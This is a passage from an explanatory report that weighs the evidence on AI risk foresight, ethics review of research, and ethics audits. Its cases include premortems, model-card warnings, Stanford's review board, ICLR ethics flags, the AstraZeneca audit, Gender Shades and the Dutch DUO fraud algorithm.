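A premortem is a much simpler aid and needs no software. A team imagines that its project has failed and explains why. The city's staff might imagine that it is 2030 and the council has scrapped the benefits tool after a scandal. Each person would then write down what went wrong. The psychologist Gary Klein made the technique popular in a 2007 article, *Performing a Project Premortem*. People can voice doubts without seeming disloyal, because everyone has to give reasons for the failure.

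Klein's article also spread the claim that imagining an event has already happened improves people's ability to correctly identify the reasons for future outcomes by 30%. It credits 1989 research by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington. Their paper, *Back to the Future*, does not support the word "correctly". The researchers asked people to explain events and examined the number and kind of reasons given, but did not score the reasons for accuracy.

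Their experiments also separated two elements of the premortem, placing an event in the past and treating it as certain. People who treated the outcome as certain gave longer explanations, with more reasons that referred to specific events. Moving the event from the future to the past had little effect by itself. The 30% figure therefore measures, at best, how much longer people's lists became, and it has the same limits as Farsight's extra harms.

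*Evaluating the Effectiveness of the PreMortem Technique on Plan Confidence* (Veinott, Klein and Wiggins, 2010) reports a later experiment on the premortem, in which 178 people judged a university's plan for a flu epidemic. The premortem lowered their confidence in the plan more than other exercises did, such as listing its pros and cons. Lower confidence is valuable for a team that is too sure of itself, but it is a drawback when the plan is good. The experiment did not show whether people had found the plan's real weaknesses.

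A premortem is still reasonable to try, since it takes an hour and might bring out a worry that nobody would otherwise mention. But the city shouldn't expect it to catch 30% more of the harms that later occur.

### Do developers warn of the harms that occur?

Researchers can also study foresight by comparing what experts warn about with what goes wrong. For *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) collected 461,181 model cards from Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. A model card is a document that describes a model and, ideally, its risks.

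Only 14% of the cards had a section on risk, and 96% of those sections were exact copies of one another. Most of the copies were blank forms, since developers had left the website's standard request for information unanswered in about 53,000 of the 64,116 risk sections. Developers named an actual risk in about 9,700 cards, or 2% of the total. The share of cards with a risk section had fallen from 17% in 2022 to 14%, perhaps because many newer models are adaptations of older ones.

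The researchers compared these warnings with the risks in the MIT AI Risk Repository, which come from published frameworks, and with 869 cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of press reports about AI failures. Developers wrote mostly about biased or toxic output (44% of their warnings) and technical failures (37%). Those categories made up 27% and 24% of the incidents. The gaps were different elsewhere:

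| Kind of risk | Developers' warnings | Researchers' risks | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Overreliance on AI and loss of human control | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Economic and environmental harms also made up 18% of the researchers' risks, compared with 4% of incidents. Rao and colleagues think this attention is justified because such harms develop slowly and rarely make the news. They are more worried about malicious use and misinformation, which both groups under-represented. These harms depend on how other people decide to use a model, which a developer can't discover by testing the model alone.

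That explanation is plausible, but the developers' percentages are not very reliable. They are based on all 37,401 mentions of a risk, including copies, so a warning that a thousand people pasted into their own model cards counts a thousand times. A language model sorted the risks into categories, and its choices matched human labels for 83% of the risks checked. Developers also usually write a model card after the model is finished, so even a perfect card would reveal little about what they foresaw at the start.

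### What the incident records leave out

Malicious use is even more prominent in records of generative AI (systems that produce text, images, audio or video). Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, read reports of 499 incidents and found malicious use in 198 of them, or 40%. Many involved deepfakes, fake but realistic recordings or images of real people. Criminals used them to impersonate company executives, for example, and others used them to make pornography of people without their consent. Most of the incidents harmed people who had not used the system.

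An earlier analysis of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI found, by contrast, that most of the harm was not malicious and that it usually fell on the person using the system. A team that wants to learn from past incidents should therefore look at systems like its own, since cases of deepfake fraud, for example, are of little use in predicting the harms of a benefits tool.

Li and colleagues also had a category for cases where a developer had failed to anticipate a plausible use, and they applied it to only six of 499 incidents. These records can't show whether developers foresaw a harm, because news stories seldom reveal what a company expected before it released a product.

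The records have other biases. They cover only single events, so they omit harms that build up over months. Journalists prefer sensational cases, companies rarely have to report problems they find during development, and employees may hide their use of AI. When a report did not make clear whether anyone was harmed, Li and colleagues assumed the worst plausible outcome. For example, when a chatbot had persuaded a user to have a dog put down, they treated the decision as a mistake.

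A newspaper might report one disastrous home visit by a benefits office but not thousands of delayed payments. Farsight and RiskLens show users past incidents from collections like these, so they may direct a team's attention towards the kinds of harm that make news.

### Why matching percentages do not prove foresight

Even with a perfect incident record, comparing percentages would not test whether developers predicted their own systems' harms. Suppose one developer warns of bias and another warns of fraud, but the first system enables fraud and the second is biased. Warnings and incidents are both split 50–50, yet both developers were wrong. Now suppose a developer lists nine kinds of bias and one kind of fraud, and only the fraud occurs. Fraud makes up 10% of the warnings and 100% of the incidents, but the developer did foresee the harm.

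Successful prevention distorts the percentages as well, because a bias that developers warn of and then remove never shows up among the incidents.

Broad categories also leave out details that a project needs. Amsterdam's worry that Smart Check might be biased would count as a correct forecast in a table of categories, even though the pilot was biased against different groups from the one the city had tried to protect. A warning should count as foresight only if it identifies the people at risk specifically enough for someone to act on it.

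A better test would compare the forecast for each system with what happened to it. Tirupathi, Daly and colleagues (2026) came closer in *LITMUS*, using a program that searches the web for evidence that a given risk applies to a given system. They took 200 cases from the AI Incident Database, removed identifying details and rewrote each one as if the system were still only planned. The program identified the risk in 196 of them. It also found a risk in 33 of 120 invented cases that were supposed to have none.

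This test still relies mostly on hindsight. The researchers gave the program the risk that had occurred and asked whether it applied, whereas a real team has to think of the risk itself. The web search could also find articles written after the incident.

One of the four misses involved the property company Zillow, which closed its home-buying business after its software mispredicted house prices. LITMUS searched for evidence about a planned system of this kind, found research on accurate price models, and rejected the risk. The research showed that such models can work, but not that a company could safely rely on one to buy houses.

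The program also treats a lack of evidence as a reason to reject a risk. Tirupathi and colleagues acknowledge that the most important risk to flag may be one that has never occurred and that nobody has written about.

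## Does ethics review change AI research projects?

A team that foresees a harm may still do nothing about it. Outside reviewers can press it to act, especially if they control something it needs, such as a grant or a place at a conference. Most researchers who answered a survey about an early review at Stanford University said the review had influenced their project's design. In a separate study, researchers traced papers that reviewers at a major AI conference had flagged for ethical concerns. Most authors had later published them without changing the methods or procedures in question. The two studies measured different things, so the contrast between their results is not strong support for early review.

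### How Stanford's review works

At US universities, ethics committees called institutional review boards protect the people who take part in a study, but under federal rules, they should not consider the long-range effects of applying its results. A project to develop a new algorithm may therefore need no ethics review, even if the algorithm could later harm thousands of people.

Stanford set up its Ethics and Society Review in 2020 to cover these wider effects. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe how it worked with a Stanford institute that funds AI research:

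1. Researchers submit a statement of a page or more with their grant proposal. They describe the risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. They then give principles for reducing those risks and explain how their design follows them.
2. The funder judges the proposals on merit and forwards only those it wants to support.
3. At least two panel members read each proposal, one who knows the field and one with a different background. The panel has included computer scientists, philosophers, historians and sociologists. Each reader writes comments and gives a private score for their level of concern, from 1 to 5.
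4. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying projects. It recommends some for funding and asks the other teams to respond.
5. Those teams reply in writing and may commit to specific safeguards. The exchanges take one to two weeks, according to Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* page.
6. The panel sends its recommendation to the funder, which makes the final decision and releases the money.

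No team gets its grant until the review ends. The panel can't refuse the money, though, and researchers can look for another funder.

The organisers added the request for safeguards after seeing early statements. Researchers had often named a risk and then argued that it was unlikely, which gave the panel nothing to improve.

### The AI tutor project

Six faculty members from computer science, education and psychology applied for a large grant to build AI tutoring systems and test them online and in schools. In their statement, they said that the tools would help teachers achieve more, and would teach alone only where no human was available. The panel asked three questions, and the team responded with commitments:

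| Panel's question | Team's commitment |
|---|---|
| What would make the system support teachers rather than replace them? | Design it on the assumption that a teacher is in the room |
| Would the data represent students from different backgrounds? | Have a team member who specialises in inclusive education lead this work, and test the system with diverse groups |
| How would the team stop the system from favouring students who were likely to stay? | Study the problem as part of the research, and work with experts on educational equity throughout |

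The third question concerned the system's goal. If the developers reward an AI tutor for keeping students engaged, it may learn to focus on those who are easy to engage and neglect those most likely to drop out, who often come from poorer families. Reviewers could see this danger in the plan, before there was a model to test.

The panel accepted the answers and passed the proposal. An outsider could check whether the software assumes that a teacher is present. The commitment to work with experts is harder to check, because it could mean anything from a single email to weekly meetings.

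The panel also accepted weaker commitments. Another team wanted to develop sensors that detect stress at work. Employers or repressive governments could use these sensors to monitor people. After several exchanges, the team promised to explain its privacy protections, and why they matter, in every paper from the project. This might influence other researchers, but it would not stop an employer from misusing the technology.

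### What the first year showed

In its first year, the panel reviewed six proposals for large grants and 35 for smaller seed grants. It sent back all six large-grant proposals and 10 of the seed proposals (29%), three of them more than once. It eventually supported all 41. The exchanges may have fixed the serious problems, or the panel may have been reluctant to refuse anyone. At least one member had wanted to veto several projects.

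The panel was better at raising issues than at suggesting solutions. For 26 of the 35 seed projects, its members pointed out an ethical issue that the researchers had not mentioned, but the study counted only six cases in which they proposed a specific way to reduce a risk. One medical researcher said the panel had not helped the team decide whether the project's benefits outweighed its harms.

Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the lead researchers of the 35 seed projects and received replies from 23 projects. Of the respondents, 58% said the review had influenced their project's design. The figure was 67% among those whose proposals the panel had sent back. The gap is small, so writing the statement and reading the comments may have had an effect even without further exchanges. One engineer described spending two hours with colleagues thinking of bad uses for their technology because they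 didn't want the panel to catch them out.

The sample was small, and the 95% confidence interval for the 58% runs from 37% to 77%. The published percentages fit 26 answers rather than 23, the number of projects that replied, so some projects probably sent more than one. Another 12 projects did not reply, so the share of all 35 that the review influenced could be anywhere from about 38%, if it influenced none of those 12, to about 72%, if it influenced all of them.

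However, in interviews with 16 of the researchers, only four could name a concrete change. One, who had been planning research on buildings and well-being, made privacy the main research question. Another changed how the team worked with local experts. Six more said it was too early in their projects to show changes, but they expected the review to shape them. Five saw no effect on their design. The last said the panel's comments might have changed the project, but they concerned data that the team had already collected, even though the review took place before funding.

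Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their survey. The respondents reported on themselves, and nobody had recorded their attitudes or habits before the review, so they might have made the same changes without it. A few had applied to this funder because of the review, which suggests they were unusually interested in ethics. The survey also left out the six large projects, all of which had gone through further exchanges with the panel.

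### Did the teams keep their commitments?

Stanford HAI (2024) told the US National Science Foundation that by November 2024 the programme had reviewed more than 160 proposals, involving over 250 researchers and $67 million in funding. Bias was a risk in 80% of the projects and deliberate misuse in 61%.

One team wanted to build a tool to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic. While preparing its statement, the team realised that someone could use the tool to design poisons. It promised to monitor how people used the tool, but the panel encouraged it to do more. The researchers consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, decided the existing guidance was inadequate, and voluntarily returned to the panel for help. The review clearly affected what this team did, but that doesn't show the finished tool was safer.

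No published study appears to have checked whether Stanford's teams kept their commitments. In 2021 Bernstein and colleagues were arranging for the funder to request a short update with each annual grant report, which would remind teams of their commitments but still rely on them to report on themselves. For the AI tutor, an outside checker could try the software, ask for test results for each group of students, and ask the equity experts how often the team had consulted them.

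For projects with complex ethical issues, the European Research Council makes the safeguards researchers promise binding by writing them into the grant contract, according to Waeiss, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Looking Beyond the IRB*. This gives the funder grounds to act if a team doesn't follow them, but someone still has to detect the breach. Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019), in *Why research ethics should add retrospective review*, argue that committees should also review research afterwards, partly because some researchers treat approval beforehand as a "tick box" exercise.

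Expanding a review programme may also weaken it. Waeiss and colleagues, who work on the Stanford review, say that reviewing hundreds or thousands of proposals would take academics a great deal of time and could turn the process into a checklist.

In an earlier British trial, a public research funder asked nanoscience researchers to list the risks of their projects in their grant applications. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) reports that none discussed future effects on society and most listed fairly minor risks, such as laboratory safety. Applicants said they lacked guidance and felt "out of their depth". Those who considered larger effects had brought in specialists from other disciplines. An early deadline therefore isn't enough by itself, and the advice from Stanford's panel may matter as much as the timing of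 its review.

### Review at publication

AI researchers publish much of their work at conferences, where reviewers can also raise ethical concerns. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest, began requiring each paper to include a statement on its broader impact. The organisers sent 13 technically strong papers with possible ethical problems to special advisers. Prunkl and colleagues report that the organisers rejected four of these and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the impact statement or removed problematic data. Removing data changes the research, but authors can revise an impact statement without changing the work it describes.

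NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist the following year. Reviewers could still flag papers, and in 2021 their most common concerns were harmful applications (52 papers) and privacy and security (51), according to NeurIPS. In 2023 they flagged 502 papers, or 3.77% of submissions (NeurIPS, 2023). These counts don't show what authors did about the concerns. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025) criticises the checklist because a paper's readers don't see it and because it encourages researchers to think of ethics as bureaucracy. The paper also found that AI music researchers made too little use of ethics statements and often failed to discuss the implications of their work in them.

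Reviewers depend on what authors tell them. One reviewer interviewed for *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research* (2025) said that reviewers can tell whether a paper addresses ethics issues, but not whether the research was done ethically. FAccT (2025) reports that reviewers and area chairs at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, flagged 45 papers that year, most often because the authors had not mentioned an ethics committee. Authors who had approval could fix this by adding a sentence, but it was too late for those who had never asked for approval to get it before collecting their data.

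When the research itself puts people at risk, rejecting the paper afterwards cannot undo that risk. For a 2015 paper, researchers measured internet censorship through the browsers of thousands of people without their knowledge or consent. After long debates, the conference committee published the paper with a note about the ethical concerns.

### What happened to 446 flagged papers

In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) used records from ICLR, a large AI conference that publishes its reviews and the papers it rejects, to study what authors did after reviewers raised an ethical concern. They searched a publication database for later versions of the flagged papers and read the 601 most promising matches to confirm that they came from the same project.

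| Group of papers | Number |
|---|---|
| Submissions to ICLR, 2021–2026 | 47,893 |
| Flagged for ethics review | 2,498 |
| Flagged, and then rejected or withdrawn | 1,857 |
| Later version found | 446 |

For each of the 446 papers, the researchers found the concern in the original review and compared the relevant parts of the two versions. They counted new wording separately from changes to the research. If a reviewer had objected that a dataset contained people's names, removing the names would count as a change to the research, while adding a paragraph that admitted the risk would count as new wording. "Procedures" covered matters such as consent, oversight and access to data, and "methods" covered data, models and tests.

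| Change related to the concern | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None visible | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly wording | 153 | 34% |
| Procedures and methods | 57 | 13% |
| Mainly procedures | 14 | 3% |
| Mainly methods | 5 | 1% |

The last three groups contain 76 papers, or 17%. Their authors had made changes such as adding safety tests, obtaining consent or restricting access to data. In the other 83%, the methods and procedures that had worried the reviewer stayed the same.

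Nishi and colleagues then read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made partial concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, but left them out of the next version. In most of these cases, only one of the three to five reviewers had mentioned ethics, and reviewers at the next conference might never learn of the concern. The researchers suggest requiring authors to disclose earlier ethics flags in confidence. They also want conferences to review a project's ethics early, while the team can still change its data collection and experiments.

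Only three of the 25 authors invited to interviews agreed. One had rewritten the introduction and abstract but left the methods and results essentially unchanged. This author compared peer review to a "coin flip".

The 17% may overstate the effect of the flags, because some authors probably changed their methods for other reasons. It may also understate it, because a team that abandons a project leaves no later version to find. The researchers found no later version of 1,411 of the 1,857 rejected or withdrawn papers. Many of those authors may have given up for technical reasons, or may still be revising their work. But suppose that ethical concerns led just 100 teams to abandon their projects. If those count as changes, the share becomes:

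(76 + 100) ÷ (446 + 100) = 32%

The study also leaves out the other 641 flagged ICLR papers, which were neither rejected nor withdrawn. Some of their authors may have changed their research to get it accepted, at the stage when reviewers had the most power over them.

Leaving the research unchanged can also be the right response to a flag. In six of the 25 cases that the researchers read closely, the relevant practice was already in place before the flag, so the authors may only have needed to describe it better. Four researchers assigned the labels and met regularly to keep them consistent, but agreement reached this way doesn't measure how often they would have agreed independently.

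### Why 58% and 17% can't be compared

| | Stanford survey | Study of flagged papers |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | Seed projects the funder wanted to support, whether risky or not | Papers that a reviewer had flagged and that later reappeared |
| What counts as an effect | The researcher says the review influenced the design | The methods or procedures in question visibly changed |
| Who judged | The researchers themselves | Outsiders who compared documents |
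| Reviewers' power | The funder holds the grant until the process ends | None over the next version |

Any of these differences could explain much of the gap. Authors who had only changed their wording might still have said in a survey that the review influenced their work. Adding all 153 of them to the 76 who changed the research gives 229 of 446, or 51%, close to Stanford's 58%.

The Stanford figure falls to 25% if it counts only researchers who named a concrete change (four of the 16 interviewed). With so few people, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 52%, even if those interviewed were typical. This range includes the 17% from the other study, so the two results are consistent with early review being much better than late review, slightly better or no better.

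### A randomised trial in laboratories

Ethics programmes can be tested in working laboratories with randomised trials. *A randomized trial of a lab-embedded discourse intervention to improve research ethics* (Plemmons, Baranski and colleagues, 2020) studied 184 members of 34 science and engineering laboratories at two US institutions. Because colleagues talk to one another, the researchers assigned whole laboratories at random, mostly within departments.

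Laboratories in the programme had two sessions, of 90 and 60 minutes, on managing data and deciding who counts as an author of a paper. Trainers used one of each laboratory's own projects as an example, and a student from that laboratory helped lead the discussion. The other laboratories only completed the surveys.

About four and a half months later, people who had attended the programme were more likely than those who had not to say that discussions in their laboratory had changed their views on ethics. They also reported more respectful discussion, fewer disagreements and a better understanding of why data and authorship policies matter. They were no more likely to say that their laboratory had a data management policy.

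These results come from unusually willing participants. Of the 458 laboratories invited at the main university, 30 (7%) completed the study, and each received $1,000 for student travel. The outcomes were also self-reported, and the trial did not test whether research practices changed.

In a follow-up study, *Deliberative Lab Communication and the Practice of Ethical Science*, Plemmons, Esterling and Gunsalus (2026) looked for signs of such changes after holding a single discussion of about 90 minutes in each of 19 laboratories at another university. They used the comparison group from the earlier trial rather than assigning laboratories at random. The survey results were again positive. However, of the 12 laboratories that supplied written data plans from before and after the discussion, nine had not changed their plans and only one had made a substantial change.

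Written plans are also an imperfect measure of practice. In later interviews, one laboratory head said the team had improved how it stored data and shared equipment without writing a new plan. Stanford's commitments could instead overstate changes in practice if a team writes down a good safeguard and never uses it.

The laboratory studies are weak evidence about whether reviews like Stanford's work, because they concerned data and authorship rather than harm from AI, and nobody's funding depended on the discussions. They do show that researchers can randomise laboratories, and that better conversations don't necessarily lead to written changes.

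### What a fair comparison would need

A funder could recruit teams with similar AI projects, save their original plans, and randomly assign whole laboratories to a review either before funding or before publication. Both groups should get the same panel and the same amount of advice. The reviewers should have similar power over each group. For example, they could withhold the grant in one and permission to publish in the other. A third group with no extra review would show how much projects change anyway, although a funder might reasonably refuse to exempt risky projects from the extra review.

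At the end, assessors who did not know which group a team was in would compare its plan with the finished paper, code and data. They would apply the same definition of change to every project and ask teams that had stopped their projects why. They would also record delays and the cost of the reviews.

Such a trial would have to be large. If late review changes 17% of projects and early review changes 30%, the funder would need about 160 projects in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. It would need more if several projects came from the same laboratory. Stanford took more than four years to review about 160 proposals in total, so the trial would probably have to be run by a national funder or by several universities together.

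## Do ethics audits change what organisations build?

Ethics audits have sometimes led companies to change a product, but most research on them records changes in procedures or in what staff say. The best-measured change came in 2018, when three companies cut the errors in their face-analysis software after outside researchers tested it. Those products were already on sale, so the case provides little evidence about the effect of audits at the start of a project.

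### Procedures, behaviour and public exposure

What an audit can change depends on what the auditors examine and who sees the results. Auditors of procedures read policies and interview staff. In a city planning a benefits tool, they might discover that nobody would have the authority to switch the model off, and the city could fix this before the model is built. They would not learn from this whether the model would treat single parents fairly.

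Auditors who test a system's behaviour feed it cases and examine the outputs. They could measure how often the tool wrongly flags single parents, and the city could then drop an input, raise the score threshold or abandon the model. But these auditors need a working system, so they start after the city has made its main choices.

In a public audit, outsiders usually test a system's behaviour and publish the results, naming the organisation. They can't order changes, but customers, journalists and politicians can use their findings. They can only test systems they can access, so they often test late in a system's life. *Impact Matters!* notes that an audit can take place before, during or after deployment, but its own method is for systems already in use.

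### AstraZeneca audits its procedures

Mökander and Floridi (2022), in *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, followed the drug company AstraZeneca for 12 months as it prepared for and went through an ethics audit. They sat in on meetings, read working documents and interviewed 18 people.

AstraZeneca uses AI to search for new drugs, analyse medical images and sort reports of side effects. In November 2020 it published a set of principles, including that its AI systems should be fair and explainable. It then wrote a compliance document and a staff handbook, set up a board to review high-risk uses, and hired an outside firm to audit its progress. In late 2021 the auditors examined how the company governed AI as a whole and looked closely at selected projects. One participant remarked, "I don't see what this has to do with AI?" The auditors asked open-ended questions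 about how and why staff had built each system, but did not test models or inspect code or datasets.

AstraZeneca had no complete list of its AI systems, so the auditors relied on the business units to help choose the projects. A unit could therefore have kept its most awkward project out of the audit. Staff also disagreed about what counted as AI, and one manager insisted that the team's large-scale analytics were just standard statistics. The company worked around the disagreement by giving examples of what its rules covered. They applied to an automated test that assigned patients to groups in a clinical trial, but not to a routine statistical test.

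Systems from suppliers were harder to audit because neither AstraZeneca nor the auditors could fully see the data behind them. Mökander and Floridi warn that a company whose rules apply only to its own systems may simply outsource sensitive projects.

The approaching audit prompted managers to talk to their teams about the principles, and business units to develop procedures to show that they were following them. Some employees worried that colleagues were focusing on the audit itself rather than its purpose. During the audit, people in some parts of the company still had not heard of the compliance document.

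These are changes in how the company worked. Mökander and Floridi deliberately did not measure effects on the AI systems, so their study can't show whether any model became fairer or safer. AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctoral studentship, although the researchers describe their work as independent and report many things the company might have preferred to omit.

The audit lasted 14 weeks and took around 2,000 person-hours, roughly a year's work for one employee. In addition, about four full-time staff coordinated AI governance during 2020 and 2021. Technical tests would have required more resources.

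### Face analysis before and after Gender Shades

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software that guesses from a photograph whether someone is male or female. The products came from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which makes Face++. The test photographs showed members of parliament and had a more even mix of sexes and skin tones than the usual test collections. All three products made the most mistakes on darker-skinned women.

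Buolamwini and Gebru sent the companies their paper privately in December 2017 and published it with the companies' names in February 2018, much as security researchers handle a software flaw. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test that August, adding Amazon and Kairos, and reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019).

| Company | Named in the first audit? | Error on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Same group, August 2018 | Error on lighter-skinned men, August 2018 |
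|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.5% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 0% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 0% |

All three named companies released new versions within about 190 days of receiving the paper. For darker-skinned women, Microsoft's error rate fell by 93%, Megvii's by 88% and IBM's by 51%. Errors across all the photographs fell too, so the companies had not closed the gap by making the software worse for other people.

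The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker than it looks because nobody had tested their software in 2017, so it may have been improving just as fast. Kairos had also responded publicly to the first audit, so it is a poor example of a company the audit had not affected. The named companies might have updated their products anyway, but IBM and Microsoft both mentioned the audit when they announced their new versions, so it probably at least led them to do the work sooner. Naming competitors together may have helped, because once one company had fixed its product, the others looked worse.

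The size of the improvement depends on how the testers count errors. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its own copy of the test, counting only the cases in which the software was more than 99% confident. The follow-up reported 16.97%. The companies could also have tuned their software to the test photographs, because although they had not received them, the first paper contained enough information to rebuild the collection.

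Fewer errors on this test did not necessarily mean less harm. NIST later examined 189 face-recognition algorithms, which perform a different task. When checking whether two photographs showed the same person, the algorithms wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones, depending on the algorithm. To make its training data more varied, IBM used photographs from the website Flickr without the consent of the people in them. More accurate face analysis can also make surveillance more effective.

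In June 2020 IBM left the face-recognition market, and Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales of the technology to US police. Campaigners had used the audit to argue for such limits, but the announcements followed mass protests against racism, and nobody can separate the audit's influence from that of the protests.

### Ten European firms try out a draft law

Companies can also assess themselves under a set procedure. *AI Impact Assessment* (Andrade and Kontschieder, 2021) describes a trial in autumn 2020 in which ten young firms tested an invented law on automated decisions. Their products included fraud detection, translation and face-swapping. Two of the firms took part only in the first week. The firms chose which existing product to assess and worked first from the text of the law alone, then received a playbook with a ten-step method and lists of values and possible harms.

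The organisers wanted each firm to identify risks, judge how serious they were, choose measures to reduce them, and decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable. All the firms found risks and were confident they could choose suitable measures. Most did not judge how serious the risks were or whether the measures were enough, partly because the draft law did not clearly ask for this. Those two steps are the most likely to lead a firm to conclude that it should not release a product.

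Before seeing the playbook, the firms focused on technical faults such as biased data. The playbook led some to consider wider effects. RiAtlas, which monitors patients' health, realised that insurers might use its results to set the terms of people's policies. Evo, which automates pricing and supply decisions, began to ask whether its product limited shoppers' freedom of choice. All the participants said they would revise their assessments.

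These findings come from very small samples. Andrade and Kontschieder report, for instance, that only 40% of participants had assessed the consequences of their safeguards before seeing the playbook. Every percentage in the same table is a multiple of 20, which fits answers from five firms rather than eight, so the 40% was probably two firms.

Some participants in the trial, which Facebook initiated and supported, said afterwards that they were revising their risk procedures or considering it. Nobody checked whether they did, or whether any product changed. Most participants estimated that a full assessment would take between 5 and 50 hours, far less than AstraZeneca's audit, though that covered a company with 76,000 employees. The report recommended that lawmakers prescribe a procedure rather than label whole sectors or uses as high-risk, and Facebook had an obvious interest in that question.

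### What auditors and ethics staff report

For *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing* (2024), Schiff, Kelley and Camacho Ibáñez interviewed 34 auditors from 23 organisations in 2022. Most of these organisations audited other companies for a fee. The auditors said clients came to them mainly because of new or expected regulation, and secondarily to protect their reputations.

Auditors and clients negotiated what each audit would cover, and outside auditors often hoped for further work from the same client, which gave them a reason to avoid the most unwelcome questions. Auditors spent more effort identifying risks than measuring or reducing them. They talked mostly to technical, legal and management staff, and seldom to the public or vulnerable groups.

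Many auditors had no specific way to tell whether an audit had succeeded. One described removing 20 inputs from a client's model and adjusting its settings, which left it with "far less disparate impact", meaning a smaller gap between groups in its results. Another said several systems she had audited were no longer in use. The audits may have contributed, or the clients may have replaced the systems for other reasons. Auditors wrote their reports almost entirely for the client, so outsiders can't check either account.

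There are more studies of ethics staff inside companies. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 of them, published between 2019 and August 2025. In the early studies, staff tested for unfairness mainly when someone happened to notice a problem. Some companies told them to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" instead of looking for bias. Studies since 2023 describe specialised jobs, regular fairness tests and, at leading firms, risk thresholds that a system must meet before deployment.

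Yet more than 120 of the 161 papers report that companies often give this work a lower priority than other AI development. A company can employ more ethics staff and still overrule them when a deadline approaches. Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, argues that competition makes this more likely, because short schedules leave less time for review and ethics teams often have only an advisory role. Frimpong relies on public documents about Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, which are weak evidence of what happened inside those companies.

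Internal checks can stop a product. According to CNA, OpenAI scrapped its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026 after its researchers raised concerns during internal testing. These were safety tests, not an ethics audit.

Most of the studies in the review relied on what people told researchers. Interviews were the main method in 106 of them, and only two used controlled experiments. People who agree to discuss ethics at work may care about it more than their colleagues do, and even an honest interviewee may not know whether a document changed a manager's mind. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft, one of the companies whose practices are at issue.

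### The charge that audits become paperwork

The US civil rights laws of the 1960s banned discrimination but left it unclear what employers had to do to comply. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), the sociologist Lauren Edelman showed that many employers responded by creating visible signs of compliance, such as equal-opportunity offices and written rules. These could show commitment to the law without much change in whom a company hired or promoted, a pattern researchers call symbolic compliance. Edelman and her colleagues later found that judges increasingly treated such structures as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked. Employers had thus helped define what it meant to obey the law.

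Andrew Selbst, a law professor who co-wrote the 2026 review, applied similar reasoning to AI in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021). Only the developer knows a system well enough to assess it in detail, so any law has to leave the developer some discretion. Selbst expects companies to use that discretion to serve their existing goals, such as making a profit and avoiding lawsuits. For example, a lawyer may advise a team not to write down a serious worry because a court could later read it, and the completed assessment would then omit the biggest risk.

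AI audits can have the same problem. An organisation can do well in an audit of procedures by keeping complete files, whatever its system does. Tests of behaviour can also become a formality. Deng and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which many practitioners ran all the fairness measures in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked results to justify their model. New York City's audit law requires employers to publish results but sets no pass mark.

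*Outsider Oversight* criticises laws and proposals that focus on audits "commissioned, executed, paid for and controlled by" the companies under examination. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) repeats a warning about "audit-washing", where powerful organisations use audits to look accountable when they are not. This can be worse than having no audit. Suppose auditors give the city 40 recommendations about record-keeping for its benefits tool, and the city adopts them all. Claimants would still face the same model and home visits, but the city could now answer their complaints by citing a favourable audit report.

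### How paperwork can still help

Edelman thought that symbolic structures could sometimes have an effect. An employer might open an equal-opportunity office for show, but its staff may come to believe in its purpose and press for real changes. Something like this may be happening in AI companies. Deng and colleagues report that practitioners said a Google guidebook had revealed risks to customers that they had overlooked. At AstraZeneca, one employee said that working with the ethics team "pushed me to think about my project in different ways".

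Selbst defends impact assessments mainly because they leave a record. Even if a company does not change its design, regulators can learn from the documents how developers make decisions and write better rules later. They can also enforce commitments made in the documents. If a city writes that it will switch off a benefits model when wrongful stoppages exceed 10 per 1,000 claims, an inspector can check whether it kept that promise.

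This defence assumes that somebody with power reads the documents. *Ethics-Based Auditing to Develop Trustworthy AI* (2021) describes such auditing as "only as good as the institutions backing it". Some companies now count good documentation towards staff performance targets. This makes the work more likely to get done, but an employee rewarded for completing the documents has little reason to write that the project should stop.

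### What sets the cases with visible change apart

*Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) reports that in 2020 Twitter users noticed that the site's automatic photo cropping often favoured white faces over Black ones. The company's own tests found a modest bias, and in 2021 it began showing most photos uncropped in its phone apps.

The other case closely resembles the benefits tool. DUO, the Dutch agency that pays student grants, used an algorithm to help choose which students to check for fraud. It stopped using it in 2023 after journalists reported that the checks fell heavily on students with a migration background. Outside auditors then used data and documents from DUO to show that the system had discriminated. In 2024 the Dutch government set aside €61 million to repay more than 10,000 students, compensating them for some of the harm years after they had suffered it.

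| Case | Who checked | Were the results public? | Did anyone test the system again? | Recorded change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
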